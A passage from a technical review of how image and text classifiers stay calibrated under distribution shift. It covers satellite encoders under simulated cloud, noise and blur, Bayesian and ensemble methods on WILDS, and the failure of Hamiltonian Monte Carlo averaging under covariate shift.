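Recalibration on rendered images also had opposite effects on the two models. Isotonic regression, which adjusts each confidence using a fitted curve that never decreases, cut the terrain classifier's ECE on the photographs by 82%, while temperature scaling multiplied the YOLO network's by 18. The YOLO network had been correct on only 54% of the pixels it labeled in the rendered images, so the fitted temperature presumably lowered its confidence sharply. On the photographs it was correct on 98.5% of the pixels it labeled, and its original confidence, close to 1, had been about right.

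## Satellite images under cloud, sensor noise and blur

According to *CBEN* (Stricker, Iwamura and Kise, 2026), clouds cover about 55% of the Earth's land surface at any time, but most of the image collections used to train satellite classifiers exclude cloudy images. Classifiers trained on these collections therefore receive their first cloudy images only when they are in use. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on large satellite image models and found none that reported a calibration metric. They then measured calibration themselves, using simulated degradation rather than real bad weather like the fog, rain and snow in the ACDC driving scenes.

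### Sixteen encoders with a small classifier on top

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. Lehmann and colleagues took 16 published encoders, froze their weights and trained only a small classifier on each one's features. This is a common way to use large satellite models because it avoids retraining them.

Eight of the encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and seven on ordinary photographs, including ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, a small version of the Swin transformer. The last, RCF, is a baseline with randomly sampled filters and no pretraining.

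For classification, the trained part on top is a single linear layer followed by a softmax. The team chose the layer's penalty on large weights to maximize accuracy and never adjusted it for calibration. The four classification data sets each have 10 to 45 classes of land use or scenery. For segmentation, the trained part is slightly larger, and the five data sets cover clouds, land cover, field boundaries and buildings.

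Every encoder gets the same kind of classifier, so the comparison between encoders is fair, but the results may not hold for networks fine-tuned as a whole. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this. It tested satellite models on real changes of region, sensor and time, and the models did about 20% worse than on familiar data, whatever the fine-tuning strategy. The study did not measure calibration.

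### How the corruptions are made

The clouds come from a program by Czerkawski, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *SatelliteCloudGenerator*. It uses Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics that draws random slopes at the points of a grid and interpolates between them, which gives smooth blotches. Adding blotches of several sizes produces a cloudlike texture, and setting all values below a threshold to zero leaves clear sky between the clouds. The result is a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, which the program uses to blend the image with a cloud:

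$$I_{\text{cloudy}} = (1 - M)\, I_{\text{clear}} + M\, I_{\text{cloud}}.$$

Where $M$ is 0.5, a ground pixel of brightness 0.2 under a cloud of brightness 0.9 becomes 0.55. The program also darkens parts of the ground to imitate shadows. From severity 1 to severity 5, the share of pixels under cloud rises from about 20% to 100%.

These simulated clouds only approximate real ones. *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Cloud Removal in Global and All-Season Sentinel-2 Imagery* (2020) criticized earlier simulations for adding the same noise to every spectral band, although real clouds affect the bands differently. The newer program sets the cloud's brightness separately for each band. Stricker and colleagues still object that clouds made from Perlin noise do not match the statistics of real ones.

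The sensor noise imitates a detector that counts photons and adds some electronic noise when it reads out the count. A pixel value $x$ becomes

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{\text{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta} + \sigma \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal random number. A Poisson count with mean $\eta x$ also has variance $\eta x$, so the first term has mean $x$ and variance $x/\eta$, and the total variance is $x/\eta + \sigma^2$. A lower $\eta$ means fewer photons and more noise. At $x = 0.25$, for instance, the photon noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 if $\eta = 100$ and 0.10 if $\eta = 25$. Each step in severity lowers $\eta$ and raises $\sigma$.

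Motion blur replaces each pixel with the average of a horizontal run of 3, 5, 9, 15 or 21 pixels. The procedure follows *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark that measured task performance but not calibration.

All three corruptions change the image before the usual normalization, which rescales each channel using averages from the clean training set. Bright clouds therefore also push the inputs outside their normal range. Lehmann and colleagues chose this order because an engineer deploying a classifier has only the training-set averages.

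### Accuracy falls and confidence hardly follows

The table gives averages over the four classification data sets. The accuracy column covers all 16 encoders, and the ECE columns leave out RCF.

| Images | Accuracy | ECE, encoders from satellite images | ECE, encoders from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
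| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The classifiers were close to calibrated on clean images. Three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier of this accuracy would get an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 on them by chance with 15 bins.

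Under the heaviest cloud, ECE ranged from 0.32 for Swin-Tiny to 0.82 for RCF, and almost every model was overconfident. Mean ECE across all 16 encoders was 0.50. Adding this to the accuracy of 0.15 gives a mean confidence of about 0.65. Confidence therefore fell by only about 0.2, while accuracy fell by 0.69.

At severity 5 the cloud covers the whole image, and often nobody could recognize the ground. In those cases, spreading the probability over all the classes is close to the right response, though it would be wrong for a photo of a dog that is still recognizable through fog.

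Sensor noise was worse than cloud. At severity 5, accuracy under sensor noise was 0.08, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing on these data sets. TerraMind, one of the satellite encoders, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.90, so its classifier gave almost full confidence to predictions that were nearly always wrong.

Motion blur did much less damage, but this depends on how strong each simulation is. In the scene classification test by Li and colleagues, motion blur was the most damaging of 12 corruptions for 15 of the 16 models, while cloud lowered most models' accuracy by only a few points. Even within one study, a 21-pixel blur smears the ground over 210 meters in images with 10-meter pixels and over 21 meters in images with 1-meter pixels.

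Real clouds have a similar effect on accuracy and confidence. In *Explaining the Effects of Clouds on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Gawlikowski, Ebel and colleagues (2022) trained five convolutional networks on cloud-free Sentinel-2 satellite images, then tested them on clear and cloudy images of the same places from the same season. Average accuracy fell from 0.61–0.75 on the clear images to 0.26–0.32 on the cloudy ones, but confidence fell far less. In one example, a network identified a body of water with 90% confidence. When clouds covered 77% of the picture and left a few buildings visible at the edge, it labeled the scene urban with 86% confidence. They did not calculate ECE, so their results confirm the direction of the error but not the sizes in the table.

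The segmentation tests included noise and blur but no cloud, because clouds are the labels in one of the data sets. ECE over pixels rose under both. From clean images to the strongest blur, it grew by a factor of 4.75 for the satellite encoders and 3.47 for the others, although segmentation quality fell by similar amounts in the two groups.

### Clean calibration rankings do not carry over

An engineer who has to choose an encoder usually compares candidates on clean data, so it matters whether their order survives the shift. Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, measures this by comparing pairs. Sixteen encoders form 120 pairs. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have the opposite order, then

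$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{120}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by accuracy on clean images and again under cloud of severity 3. The $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.39, with about 83 pairs keeping their order and 37 switching. For ECE, $\tau$ was only 0.07, with about 64 pairs keeping their order and 56 switching, which is close to an even split. At severity 5, $\tau$ for ECE was 0.04. Clean accuracy predicted ECE under cloud slightly better than clean ECE did, with a $\tau$ of 0.27.

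Published results for single encoders show that clean ECE is a poor predictor of ECE under cloud. Six encoders had nearly the same clean ECE, between 0.023 and 0.027, but their ECE ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 under cloud of severity 3.

The sign of the calibration error, which ECE leaves out, explains part of the poor transfer. Swin-Tiny and a satellite encoder called Prithvi had the highest ECE on clean images, at 0.064 and 0.062. Under cloud of severity 3, Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE, 0.09, and Prithvi the second highest, 0.59. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images lowered Prithvi's ECE under that cloud by 0.066 and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069. This pattern would arise if Prithvi was overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny was underconfident, which would give Swin-Tiny the same kind of margin against overconfidence under shift as the newer ImageNet models. In that case, ranking the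 models by the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images would have put the two at opposite ends.

Since Swin-Tiny went from last place to first, it switched order with every other encoder. Without it, $\tau$ rises from 0.07 to a little over 0.2, which is still weak, but a correlation over 16 encoders can depend this much on one of them. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals are wide and rely more on the finding that the correlation decays with severity under all three corruptions. Minderer and colleagues had found that clean calibration rankings did carry over on ImageNet.

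The advantage of accuracy rankings also has limits. Under sensor noise, the $\tau$ for accuracy was 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5. In segmentation under noise, neither the rankings by ECE nor those by segmentation quality remained stable.

The encoders' ECE rankings under cloud were similar at severities 3 and 5, however ($\tau$ = 0.72). A test on moderately cloudy images would therefore be a good guide to how the encoders rank under heavy cloud. It would be less useful for other corruptions, since Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated encoder under cloud but only average under motion blur.

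### Why satellite encoders may be more overconfident

The encoders pretrained on satellite images were no more accurate than the others on clean data and slightly less accurate under shift. Their mean ECE was higher at all five severities of all three corruptions. On the two data sets where every encoder received the same three color channels, the ECE under cloud of severity 3 was still 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others, so the difference in input bands does not explain the gap. Both groups had an ECE of about 0.02 on clean images.

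Lehmann and colleagues propose that the satellite encoders are too rigid, so their features change too little when the image degrades. The linear layer computes its logits from these features, so if they barely change, neither does the confidence.

To measure rigidity they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ contain one row of features for each clean image and $Y$ the features of the corrupted versions, with the mean of every column subtracted. Then

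$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images keep the same arrangement relative to each other, apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale.

Four observations support the proposal:

- At the last layer, CKA between clean and corrupted images averaged about 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others.
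- In the satellite encoders, how far an image's features moved had almost no correlation with confidence (−0.07). In the others, larger movements went with lower confidence, but only slightly (−0.17).
- About 14% of the satellite encoders' predictions combined a large movement, a confidence above 0.9 and a wrong answer, compared with 6% for the others.
- Across encoders, a higher CKA went with a larger rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. The median rank correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 were statistically significant.

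This evidence is correlational, a limitation stated in the study. The 15 combinations reuse the same encoders, so they aren't independent tests. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Training on photographs often includes artificially blurred and recolored images, which could teach an encoder to respond usefully to such changes. Panopticon, a satellite encoder, had a high CKA of 0.79 but made the fewest confident errors of this kind, so rigidity alone is not enough to cause overconfidence.

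The explanation also has to account for the collapse in accuracy, since unchanged features would have given unchanged predictions. CKA can miss feature changes that alter predictions. Suppose cloud adds the same vector $c$ to the features of every image. CKA subtracts the column means, which removes $c$, so the CKA between clean and cloudy features is exactly 1. But if the linear layer has weight matrix $W$, the logits of every image change by $Wc$, which could push most images into one class with high confidence. Results on real clouds give some evidence of such a shared shift. The ResNet-50 that Gawlikowski and colleagues examined labeled 48% of cloudy grassland images as cropland, twice the share it labeled correctly.

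CKA can also miss changes in directions where the features vary little. Lehmann and colleagues used the participation ratio, $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$, to count the directions that carry much of the variation, where $\lambda_k$ is the variation along direction $k$. The ratio equals 10 if ten directions carry equal amounts and the rest carry none. It averaged about 13 for the satellite encoders and about 31 for the others. Because the satellite encoders have so few dominant directions, a cloud could erase class information in the weaker ones while CKA stays high.

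Only an experiment could settle the cause. It would have to train encoders that differ in nothing but their pretraining images.

### Three remedies

Temperature scaling, with one temperature per classifier fitted on 400 clean images, did not help on average. Under cloud of severity 3, the mean ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. As with the LiDAR network, there was little miscalibration on clean data for a temperature to correct. Scaling also had opposite effects on some classifiers, such as Prithvi and Swin-Tiny.

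Each deep ensemble in this study consists of five linear layers on the same frozen encoder. At severity 3, the ensembles lowered ECE by an average of 0.039 for the satellite encoders and 0.007 for the others. At severity 5, the reduction was 0.065 for the satellite encoders, and the others did not improve. Prithvi's ensemble had a lower ECE than the single layer at severity 3 but a higher one at severity 5.

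The predictions of the five linear layers cannot differ much, because training a linear layer with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. All five approach the same weights and differ only through their random starts and the randomness of training. The sub-ensemble on driving scenes had a similar limitation. Separately trained deep networks can differ more because they have many possible solutions. Some of the gain here may come from the optimizer rather than from averaging, since the team trained the ensemble members with a different optimizer from the single layer.

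The third remedy replaces the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution over functions from features to logits. The team first tried a flexible Gaussian process, which gave unstable results for several encoders, and then settled on a linear one. The linear version amounts to a linear layer with uncertain weights, much like the last-layer method of Kristiadi and colleagues. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

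Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the images are cloudy. If heavy cloud raises the linear layer's ECE to 0.50 and the Gaussian process's to 0.25, then simply averaging the ECE of clear and cloudy images favors the Gaussian process once more than about 22% of the images are heavily clouded. The Gaussian process also seems to be less confident on all images, which would make it underconfident on clear ones.

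Training on cloudy images may work better than any correction applied after training. Stricker and colleagues collected real cloudy images together with radar images, since radar penetrates cloud. Models trained on radar and clear optical images lost 23 to 33 percentage points of average precision when the optical images were cloudy. Adding cloudy images to the training data raised average precision on cloudy test cases by 17 to 29 points. Average precision depends only on the order of the predictions, so it is unclear whether the probabilities also became better calibrated.

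### Declining to answer

A classifier's confidence might still identify the answers most likely to be wrong even if it can't be trusted as a probability. A system could then pass its least confident predictions to a person, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. Lehmann and colleagues had each classifier decline the least confident 10% of its predictions and measured how much accuracy rose on the rest. The gain shrank toward zero as corruption severity rose, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative, meaning the declined predictions were right more often than the rest.

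Many of the errors were made with high confidence, so a confidence threshold chosen on clean images fails to filter them out. Under the heaviest cloud, nearly every prediction still passed the threshold, although mean accuracy was 0.15.

Declining only 10% of images would not have helped much. At accuracy $a$, the best possible result is to decline only wrong answers, which raises accuracy to $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. This maximum gain is 0.093 on clean images but 0.017 when accuracy is 0.15, so the observed gain shrinks partly because the maximum falls with accuracy.

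The study's other measure is based on the curve of the error rate among answered predictions against the share answered, so it does not require a fixed share of declined predictions. It is the area under this curve minus the area for a perfect ordering, in which every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. This excess area is zero for a perfect ordering and $-a \ln a$ for confidence that carries no information about correctness, where $a$ is the accuracy.

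| Images | Mean accuracy | Measured excess area | Excess area if confidence were uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The last column treats the average over encoders and data sets as one classifier, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that confidence was still somewhat useful for ranking predictions under heavy cloud, but much less so than on clean images.

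A system could also use signals other than confidence to decide when to abstain. The network's outputs alone are not very good at detecting clouds. Even with the best of several scores, Gawlikowski and colleagues could tell cloudy images from clear ones in only about two-thirds of cases. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* introduces TARDIS, a detector that uses a trained network's internal features without changing the network.

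*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) uses a small decision tree to accept or reject each prediction when mapping burn scars, floods and landslides. The tree combines measures of how unusual the terrain is compared with the pretraining data, how far the features are from familiar ones, and how much an ensemble disagrees. For burn scars, a third of all predictions failed the paper's quality standard. Among the half rated most reliable, 9.0% failed when the tree did the rating, compared with 13.7% when ensemble disagreement was used alone.

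The gains were smaller elsewhere. For floods, the two failure rates at the same share of answers were 10.7% and 10.8%. For landslides, the combination was slightly worse, though the test set had only 68 images. Averaged over all shares, the combination had the lowest risk on all three tasks. The team limited the cloud cover in the flood images, so these results don't show whether the method would detect the confident errors that heavy cloud causes.

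## Bayesian methods on real-world shifts in images and text

Bayesian methods average a network's predictions over many plausible settings of its weights. The ensembles in the satellite study could hardly do this, because their members shared a frozen encoder. That study's clouds were also computer-generated. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), Seligmann, Becker and colleagues trained whole networks on photographs, satellite images, microscope images and text, and measured calibration under naturally occurring shifts. Ensembles made the image networks much less overconfident but did almost nothing for the text networks.

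### The WILDS data sets

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) collects ten data sets in which training and test data differ for practical reasons, such as a new camera, laboratory or customer. Some tests use sources absent from training, while others use sources seen in training and score the network on the one where it does worst. In one example, a satellite image classifier was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

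Seligmann and colleagues used six of the ten for their main comparison:

| Data set | Task | What changes | Examples | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | name the animal in a camera-trap photo, 182 classes | camera location | 203,029 | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | name the land use in a satellite image, 62 classes | later years, scored by region | 523,846 | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received | laboratory batch | 125,510 | ResNet-50 |
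| PovertyMap | estimate an area's wealth from a satellite image | country | 19,669 | ResNet-18 |
| CivilComments | decide whether an online comment is toxic | mix of demographic groups | 448,000 | DistilBERT |
| Amazon | predict a review's star rating, 1 to 5 | reviewer | 539,502 | DistilBERT |

DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, and DistilBERT is a small transformer for text. Except on PovertyMap, every network started from pretrained weights.

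Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only shifts that substantially lowered performance. They examined others, such as restaurant reviews by new users, but left them out because accuracy barely fell. WILDS is therefore useful for studying natural shifts that lower performance, but not for estimating how common they are.

### One solution or several

The posterior $p(w \mid D)$ is the plausibility of each setting $w$ of the weights given the training data $D$. It has many peaks, and practical methods can only approximate it. Ordinary training finds one peak and keeps only the weights at its top.

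Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) uses the path of the optimizer to estimate how broad that peak is. Late in training the weights keep moving around the top, and SWAG stores a copy of them at intervals. With $T$ copies $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the mean and variance of each weight are

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^2 - \bar{w}^2.$$

The copies also show which weights tend to move together. SWAG builds a Gaussian from this information, draws new weights from it and averages the resulting predictions. The more a weight moved across the copies, the more it varies between draws.

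The Laplace approximation and last-layer variational inference also describe the region around one peak. Laplace estimates the peak's width from the curvature of the loss, while variational inference learns it during training. A deep ensemble keeps a single point on each of several peaks. Seligmann and colleagues also combined the two approaches by training several networks with SWAG or another single-peak method and averaging their predictions.

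Training with SWAG took up to 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, and last-layer variational inference took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long. Laplace added almost no training time. Training an ensemble of five models with any of these methods takes five times as long as training one.

### Animals, land use and cells

Seligmann and colleagues subtract confidence from accuracy, so the gaps below have the opposite sign from theirs. A positive gap means overconfidence.

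| Method | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam gap | FMoW accuracy, worst region | FMoW gap, worst region | RxRx1 accuracy | RxRx1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.708 | +0.140 | 0.310 | +0.526 | 0.083 | +0.262 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.710 | +0.138 | 0.307 | +0.520 | 0.083 | +0.288 |
| SWAG | 0.733 | +0.117 | 0.308 | +0.500 | 0.086 | +0.301 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.694 | +0.052 | 0.212 | +0.590 | 0.010 | +0.099 |
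| Last-layer variational | 0.718 | +0.093 | 0.306 | +0.448 | 0.038 | +0.045 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.752 | +0.015 | 0.342 | +0.271 | 0.122 | +0.061 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | 0.762 | +0.033 | 0.338 | +0.270 | 0.126 | +0.078 |
| Ensemble of Laplace | 0.739 | −0.046 | 0.301 | +0.123 | – | – |

The deep ensemble was more accurate than the single network on all three tasks and much less overconfident. Methods that approximate only one peak of the posterior helped less, and not reliably. SWAG narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on iWildCam but widened it on RxRx1. Replacing the ordinary members of an ensemble with SWAG networks changed little.

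Even the ensemble was poorly calibrated on FMoW. In the worst region, its mean confidence was 61% and its accuracy was 34%, compared with about 84% and 31% for the single network.

Last-layer variational inference had the smallest calibration gap on RxRx1, but its accuracy was less than half the single network's. A model that has learned little can still have a small calibration error, like the classifier that outputs 0.5 for every cat and dog.

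Much of the overconfidence was present before the shift. The single iWildCam network already had a gap of +0.104 on photographs from familiar cameras, compared with +0.140 on those from new cameras. On RxRx1, the gap rose from +0.232 on familiar batches to +0.262 on new ones. On the corruption benchmarks, by contrast, the networks are nearly calibrated on clean images. For these natural shifts, a good part of the problem is ordinary overfitting, which one can detect and correct without shifted data.

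The margins of error for the ensembles are too narrow because any two ensembles share four of their five members. To save computation, the researchers trained six networks per method and formed each ensemble by leaving one out. The differences between the ensembles and the single networks are large enough to remain clear with wider margins, but the differences between kinds of ensemble may not be.

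On PovertyMap, the network predicts wealth as a normal distribution, so good calibration means that a 90% interval, for example, contains the true value 90% of the time. Averaged over ten interval sizes, the single network's intervals contained the true value 38 percentage points less often than they should have in new countries, and 35 points less often in countries seen in training. In new countries, the shortfall was 28 points for the deep ensemble and 21 points for rank-1 variational inference, which learns distributions over two vectors per layer and uses them to rescale that layer's weights.

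The single network could not widen its bell curve in unfamiliar countries, because the researchers fixed the width at the value it learned in training. An average of several bell curves becomes wider when their centers are farther apart.

### Lower confidence is not always better calibration

Averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence where its members disagree. On iWildCam, the ensemble's mean confidence was 0.081 lower than the single network's and its accuracy was 0.044 higher, so lower confidence accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the members are already close to calibrated, the same drop in confidence makes the ensemble underconfident.

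On iWildCam, a single Laplace network was overconfident by 0.052, while the ensemble of Laplace networks was underconfident by 0.046. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.046, because it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images show the effect at each severity:

| Method | Gap, clean | Gap, severity 1 | Gap, severity 3 | Gap, severity 5 | Accuracy, severity 5 |
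|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | +0.045 | +0.080 | +0.128 | +0.217 | 0.689 |
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.040 | +0.074 | +0.119 | +0.203 | 0.690 |
| SWAG | −0.042 | −0.047 | −0.031 | +0.012 | 0.696 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.027 | +0.075 | 0.733 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | −0.099 | −0.117 | −0.117 | −0.082 | 0.728 |

At severity 5 the single SWAG network was almost perfectly calibrated, partly because it started out underconfident, like the newer ImageNet models. From clean images to severity 5, the accuracy of the ensemble of SWAG networks fell by 0.212 and its confidence by 0.195, so the gap between them barely changed, although this ensemble looks worse calibrated than the deep ensemble at every severity. The deep ensemble's confidence fell 0.078 less than its accuracy, and the single network's fell 0.172 less.

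A constant calibration gap is easier to correct than one that grows with corruption. A temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, should remove most of the SWAG ensemble's underconfidence and leave it close to calibrated under corruption too, though Seligmann and colleagues did not try this.

### Why two studies disagree about Laplace

Daxberger and colleagues had tested last-layer Laplace on five WILDS tasks two years earlier and found it much better calibrated than the single network and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data. However, on FMoW, a task in both studies, Seligmann and colleagues found it less accurate and more overconfident than the single network.

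Daxberger and colleagues used a formula to approximate the average over weights directly, while Seligmann and colleagues drew ten sets of weights and averaged their predictions, to treat all methods alike. With many classes, ten draws can be too few. Suppose every draw adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit, and the right class's logit is 2 higher than all the others before the noise is added. With two classes, the right class still has the highest logit in 92% of draws. With the 1,139 classes of RxRx1, it does in only about 11%, because the noise usually lifts at least one other class above it.

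On RxRx1, increasing the draws to 100 raised accuracy from 0.010 to 0.061, still below the single network's 0.083. On FMoW, even 1,000 draws raised accuracy only from about 0.22 to 0.24, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. Seligmann and colleagues think the main reason is that the earlier study started from networks that the WILDS team had already trained.

The form of the Gaussian also matters. For CIFAR-10 and CivilComments, Seligmann and colleagues used a diagonal Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent. Daxberger and colleagues had found that diagonal versions do significantly worse than versions that keep some of the correlations between weights. This may be why Laplace barely changed the CIFAR-10 gaps in the table above.

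### Comments and reviews

On the two text tasks the ranking of methods changed:

| Method | CivilComments accuracy | CivilComments gap | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group gap | Amazon accuracy | Amazon gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.916 | +0.012 | 0.420 | +0.353 | 0.655 | +0.067 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.916 | +0.010 | 0.419 | +0.349 | 0.659 | +0.058 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.918 | −0.006 | 0.326 | +0.417 | 0.657 | +0.019 |
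| SWAG | 0.877 | −0.152 | 0.448 | +0.184 | 0.639 | −0.031 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.916 | +0.011 | 0.424 | +0.347 | 0.654 | +0.067 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.918 | +0.056 | 0.537 | +0.361 | 0.695 | +0.154 |
| Ensemble of last-layer variational | 0.922 | +0.041 | 0.525 | +0.338 | 0.709 | +0.105 |

Last-layer variational inference was the most accurate single model on Amazon and among the most accurate on the worst group in CivilComments, but it was more overconfident than the ordinary network. To check whether its accuracy came from weaker regularization, Seligmann and colleagues reduced the ordinary network's weight decay. This raised the network's accuracy on CivilComments, but not to the same level. They also restricted SWAG and dropout to the last layer on Amazon, and neither became as accurate as last-layer variational inference.

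SWAG had the smallest calibration gap on the worst group of comments, but its gap over all comments was −0.152, while the ordinary network was nearly calibrated over all comments. SWAG seems to have lowered confidence everywhere, which helped on the one group where confidence was far too high.

The worst-group gaps are also hard to interpret because the WILDS groups combine a demographic mention with the true label, so one group might contain only toxic comments that mention a certain religion. Selecting test examples by their true label can make even a perfectly calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 comments a 90% chance of being harmless, and 100 of them are toxic. On the toxic comments alone, its accuracy is 0 and its confidence is 0.9, a gap of +0.9. On the harmless comments the gap is −0.1, and over all the comments it is zero. Part of the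 +0.353 gap therefore comes from how the group was chosen.

The Amazon dataset does not have this problem, and its shift was mild. From reviewers the single network had seen to new reviewers, its accuracy fell from 0.678 to 0.655 and its calibration gap rose from +0.049 to +0.067.

### Why the text ensembles gained nothing

A deep ensemble of DistilBERT networks had almost the same accuracy and confidence as a single network, so its members must have made nearly the same predictions. Seligmann and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning starts every member from the same pretrained weights, so the members stay close to each other and end up in the same mode of the posterior.

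That can't be the full explanation, because the image networks on iWildCam, FMoW and RxRx1 also started from shared ImageNet weights, with only a new last layer randomly initialized, and their ensembles did very well. Training length was also similar, at about 97,000 steps on iWildCam and 84,000 on CivilComments.

Two other differences might matter. The text networks were trained with learning rates 3 to 10 times lower than those of the image networks, so their weights probably changed less. DistilBERT was also pretrained on ordinary text, which is similar to comments and reviews, whereas a network pretrained on photographs has to change more before it can classify cells. The study did not separate the effects of these differences, and since both text tasks used DistilBERT, the failure could also be specific to that network.

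### When accurate averaging does harm

The methods above are all rough approximations of the Bayesian average. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a closer approximation was less robust. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings in proportion to their plausibility if it runs long enough. It needs so much computation that even small networks took hours on eight processors.

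On the standard CIFAR-10 test images, a 20-layer ResNet that averaged over these samples was over five percentage points more accurate than one trained in the usual way. But on heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the usual network. On handwritten digits with simulated fog, one version of a small Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

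They trace the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. Handwritten digits in MNIST always have black corners, so those pixels are always zero, and a first-layer weight $w_1$ attached to one of them never affects a prediction. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ then does not depend on $w_1$. If the prior treats $w_1$ as independent of the other weights $w_{\text{rest}}$, Bayes' rule gives

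$$p(w \mid D) = p(w_1)\; p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D).$$

The training data don't constrain $w_1$, so its value in every posterior sample is a random draw from the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes it to zero, the prior's most likely value.

This makes no difference until a corruption makes the corner pixels nonzero. If noise gives 100 corner pixels a value of 0.5 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2, together they add a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.2 \times \sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 1$ to each hidden unit's input, whereas they add nothing in the ordinary network.

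The problem is not limited to black pixels. If two neighboring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training image, one can write their contribution to a unit as

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2).$$

The last term is zero throughout training, so the data determine only $w_1 + w_2$. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal width, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. The term becomes nonzero when noise makes the pixels unequal. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any linear relation that holds across all the training images, and for relations within the small patches that a convolutional filter covers.

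The experimental results are consistent with the proof. When noise was added to MNIST digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the Bayesian network failed, while the ordinary one was barely affected. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two did about equally well. The Bayesian networks also did better on rotated or shifted digits than on noisy ones, since rotation and shifting tend to preserve the linear relations.

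Izmailov and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods that need less compute did well in the 2019 benchmark because most of them stay close to ordinary training. Weight decay keeps the undetermined weights near zero in every member of a deep ensemble. SWAG builds its Gaussian from the weights that ordinary training passes through, and dropout modifies ordinary training. On this account, these methods are robust partly because they approximate the Bayesian average poorly.

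A better prior can also reduce the problem. Izmailov and colleagues propose giving the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is tiny. In a direction where the training data never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the undetermined weights stay near zero. With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with deep ensembles on most shifts, but they were less accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

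All these results concern accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues also measured calibration, using published Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for CIFAR-10. At severity 5 the averaged network was less accurate than the ordinary network (0.592 against 0.689), but it was much less overconfident (by 0.054 against 0.217) and had a better negative log-likelihood (1.23 against 1.49). Its gap was small largely because it was already underconfident by 0.068 on clean images. Other researchers have questioned whether these samples represent the true posterior, since separate runs of the sampler disagree.

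### Fine-tuned language models on new question sets

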